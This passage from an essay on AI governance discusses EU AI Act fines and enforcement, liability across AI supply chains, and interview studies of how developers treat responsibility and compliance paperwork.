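where T is the company's worldwide annual turnover. The two amounts are equal when T is €500 million. A company with a turnover of €200 billion could owe up to €6 billion, which is too much to treat as a minor business expense. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory owe three-quarters of it. Refusing a request for information can bring a fine by itself, and the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports. Without that rule, a company could avoid a penalty for a bad model by refusing to let anyone look at it.

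The Act also has a voluntary code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others have signed. Unlike the White House Accord, the code is backed by a law that the regulator can still enforce if a signatory ignores the code.

Some European rules do more than require documents. From 2 December 2026, a package of changes bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also reports that the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise other AI systems in their own countries. A complaint about a biased hiring assistant could therefore involve two regulators, one for the underlying model and one for the product an employer bought.

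### Liability and the supply chain

Under liability law, anyone who suffers harm can consider suing, whether or not a regulator has chosen to investigate the company. Nobody needs to have foreseen the harm and written a rule against it. But liability works much better when victims can show what they lost and who caused it. An applicant who can show that a program rejected her because of her race has a clear loss and knows whom to sue. A family that loses its home in a flood cannot show which developer's emissions caused the flood, and when a model demeans a religious group, its members may have no individual loss to show.

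Even when a loss is clear, it can be hard to assign responsibility among the many parties involved, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that organisations along an AI supply chain can blame one another and seldom keep good records, so an injured person may be unable to find where things went wrong. Authorities can sometimes avoid this problem by penalising a particular act. The American communications regulator fined a telephone company, Lingo Telecom, $1 million for transmitting calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, without having to settle how much blame belonged to whoever made the imitation possible.

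### Whose job developers think it is

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Guidelines on responsible AI often ask engineers to consider how their systems might do harm, but many of those interviewed thought such questions were beyond their power or ability to answer, or were not their responsibility. They often thought the work belonged to people earlier or later in the supply chain, and organisations tended to leave it to junior staff.

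The cause, in this account, is modularity, the practice of building software from ready-made parts. An engineer needs to know how to use a part but not how it works inside. This makes large systems possible, but it also means that no one person may have the knowledge needed to answer ethical questions. The person who trains a model may not know how somebody else collected the data, and both may be unaware that an employer will use the model to reject applicants. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, compares this to Nike, which at first disclaimed responsibility for the sweatshops that made its shoes on the grounds that a subcontractor ran them.

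Ignorance of this kind is an obstacle, but companies can reduce it. Widder suggests that they could state who is responsible for each ethical task, or pass more information along with each part. An engineer who receives that information can no longer say that she had no way of knowing. The EU has made a version of the second idea law by requiring providers to inform the businesses that build on their models.

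*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes in interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, all of whom had worked on reducing the risks of their products. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they thought lay outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left the rest to the organisation. The developers prioritised risks that threatened the product, such as poor performance or loss of users, and paid less attention to users' privacy and to job losses. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost of safeguards, and 12 said that safeguards made their agents less useful.

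These attitudes persisted at IBM even though it has an AI ethics board. The sample comes from one company, and developers who had never dealt with risks might have shown even less concern. However, one developer interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) argued that his peers could not shift responsibility onto the data.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Before about 2022, many developers did not see fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it often did so informally or after a scandal. Later studies found more specialist staff and regular testing, and some companies counted good documentation in employees' performance reviews. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, in which people may have said what sounded respectable. Only two of the 161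 studies included a controlled experiment, and only nine included participants from Asia.

### When ethics becomes compliance

In the same review, European developers were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others, and often mentioned EU rules as the reason. Privacy came first in all four surveys that asked developers to rank ethical concerns, which Deng and colleagues link to the strength of existing privacy law. The ranking of fairness varied between surveys. At IBM, 11 of 35 developers said that the cost of breaking regulations affected which risks they dealt with first. Legal duties seem to direct ethical concern towards whatever the law covers rather than crowd it out, and a developer who spends her time on privacy rules may have less left for a harm that no law mentions.

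A rule can also produce only paperwork. Studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment, where laws against discrimination already apply, found that organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided the support or expertise to do it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates and training on responsible AI. Data scientists ignored most of the templates. One filled in the parts that helped with her immediate task and skipped fairness. One team completed its forms after finishing the work, solely to show clients that it had complied.

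Another developer said she would use the templates only if someone made her. Her remark supports having rules, since she would do nothing without one, though a critic of compliance could also quote it to argue that rules produce empty gestures. Mittelstadt, who recognizes the limits of codes, thinks it is unacceptable for people to have to rely on developers' personal convictions to protect their interests. A legal duty also helps developers who do have convictions. An engineer who wants a bias test can tell her manager that the law requires it, instead of having to win an argument about ethics or risk her job.

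Nahar and colleagues also tried to change the box-ticking attitude itself. They used a language model to write surprising stories about harm from the participants' own systems. In one, a program learned to delay repairs to a little-used lift that was the only one a disabled employee could use. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and thought of many more types of harm. The researchers could not tell whether the effect would last, but it suggests that some developers tick boxes more because they fail to imagine harms than because they don't care about them.

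Mittelstadt's deeper worry is that turning ethics into a technical task protects it from democratic debate. This objection is strong against a checklist that a company writes for itself, but weaker against a law, which a parliament has debated and voters can ask to have changed. The greater danger with a law is that a company treats the legal minimum as its whole duty. Some American employers did this with the 80 per cent rule on selection rates, and a company can likewise file every document the AI Act requires for a product it should not have built.

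How much a developer's half-hearted attitude matters depends on what the law requires. A bored engineer can read an electricity meter as accurately as a committed one, and a regulator can repeat a legally required hiring test on matched applications. But when a form asks who might suffer from a product, a developer can quickly answer "nobody", and a regulator may have no easy way to show that this is wrong. Lawmakers who expect grudging compliance can therefore require results that others can check, and put questions about harm to the people who might suffer it as well as to the developer.
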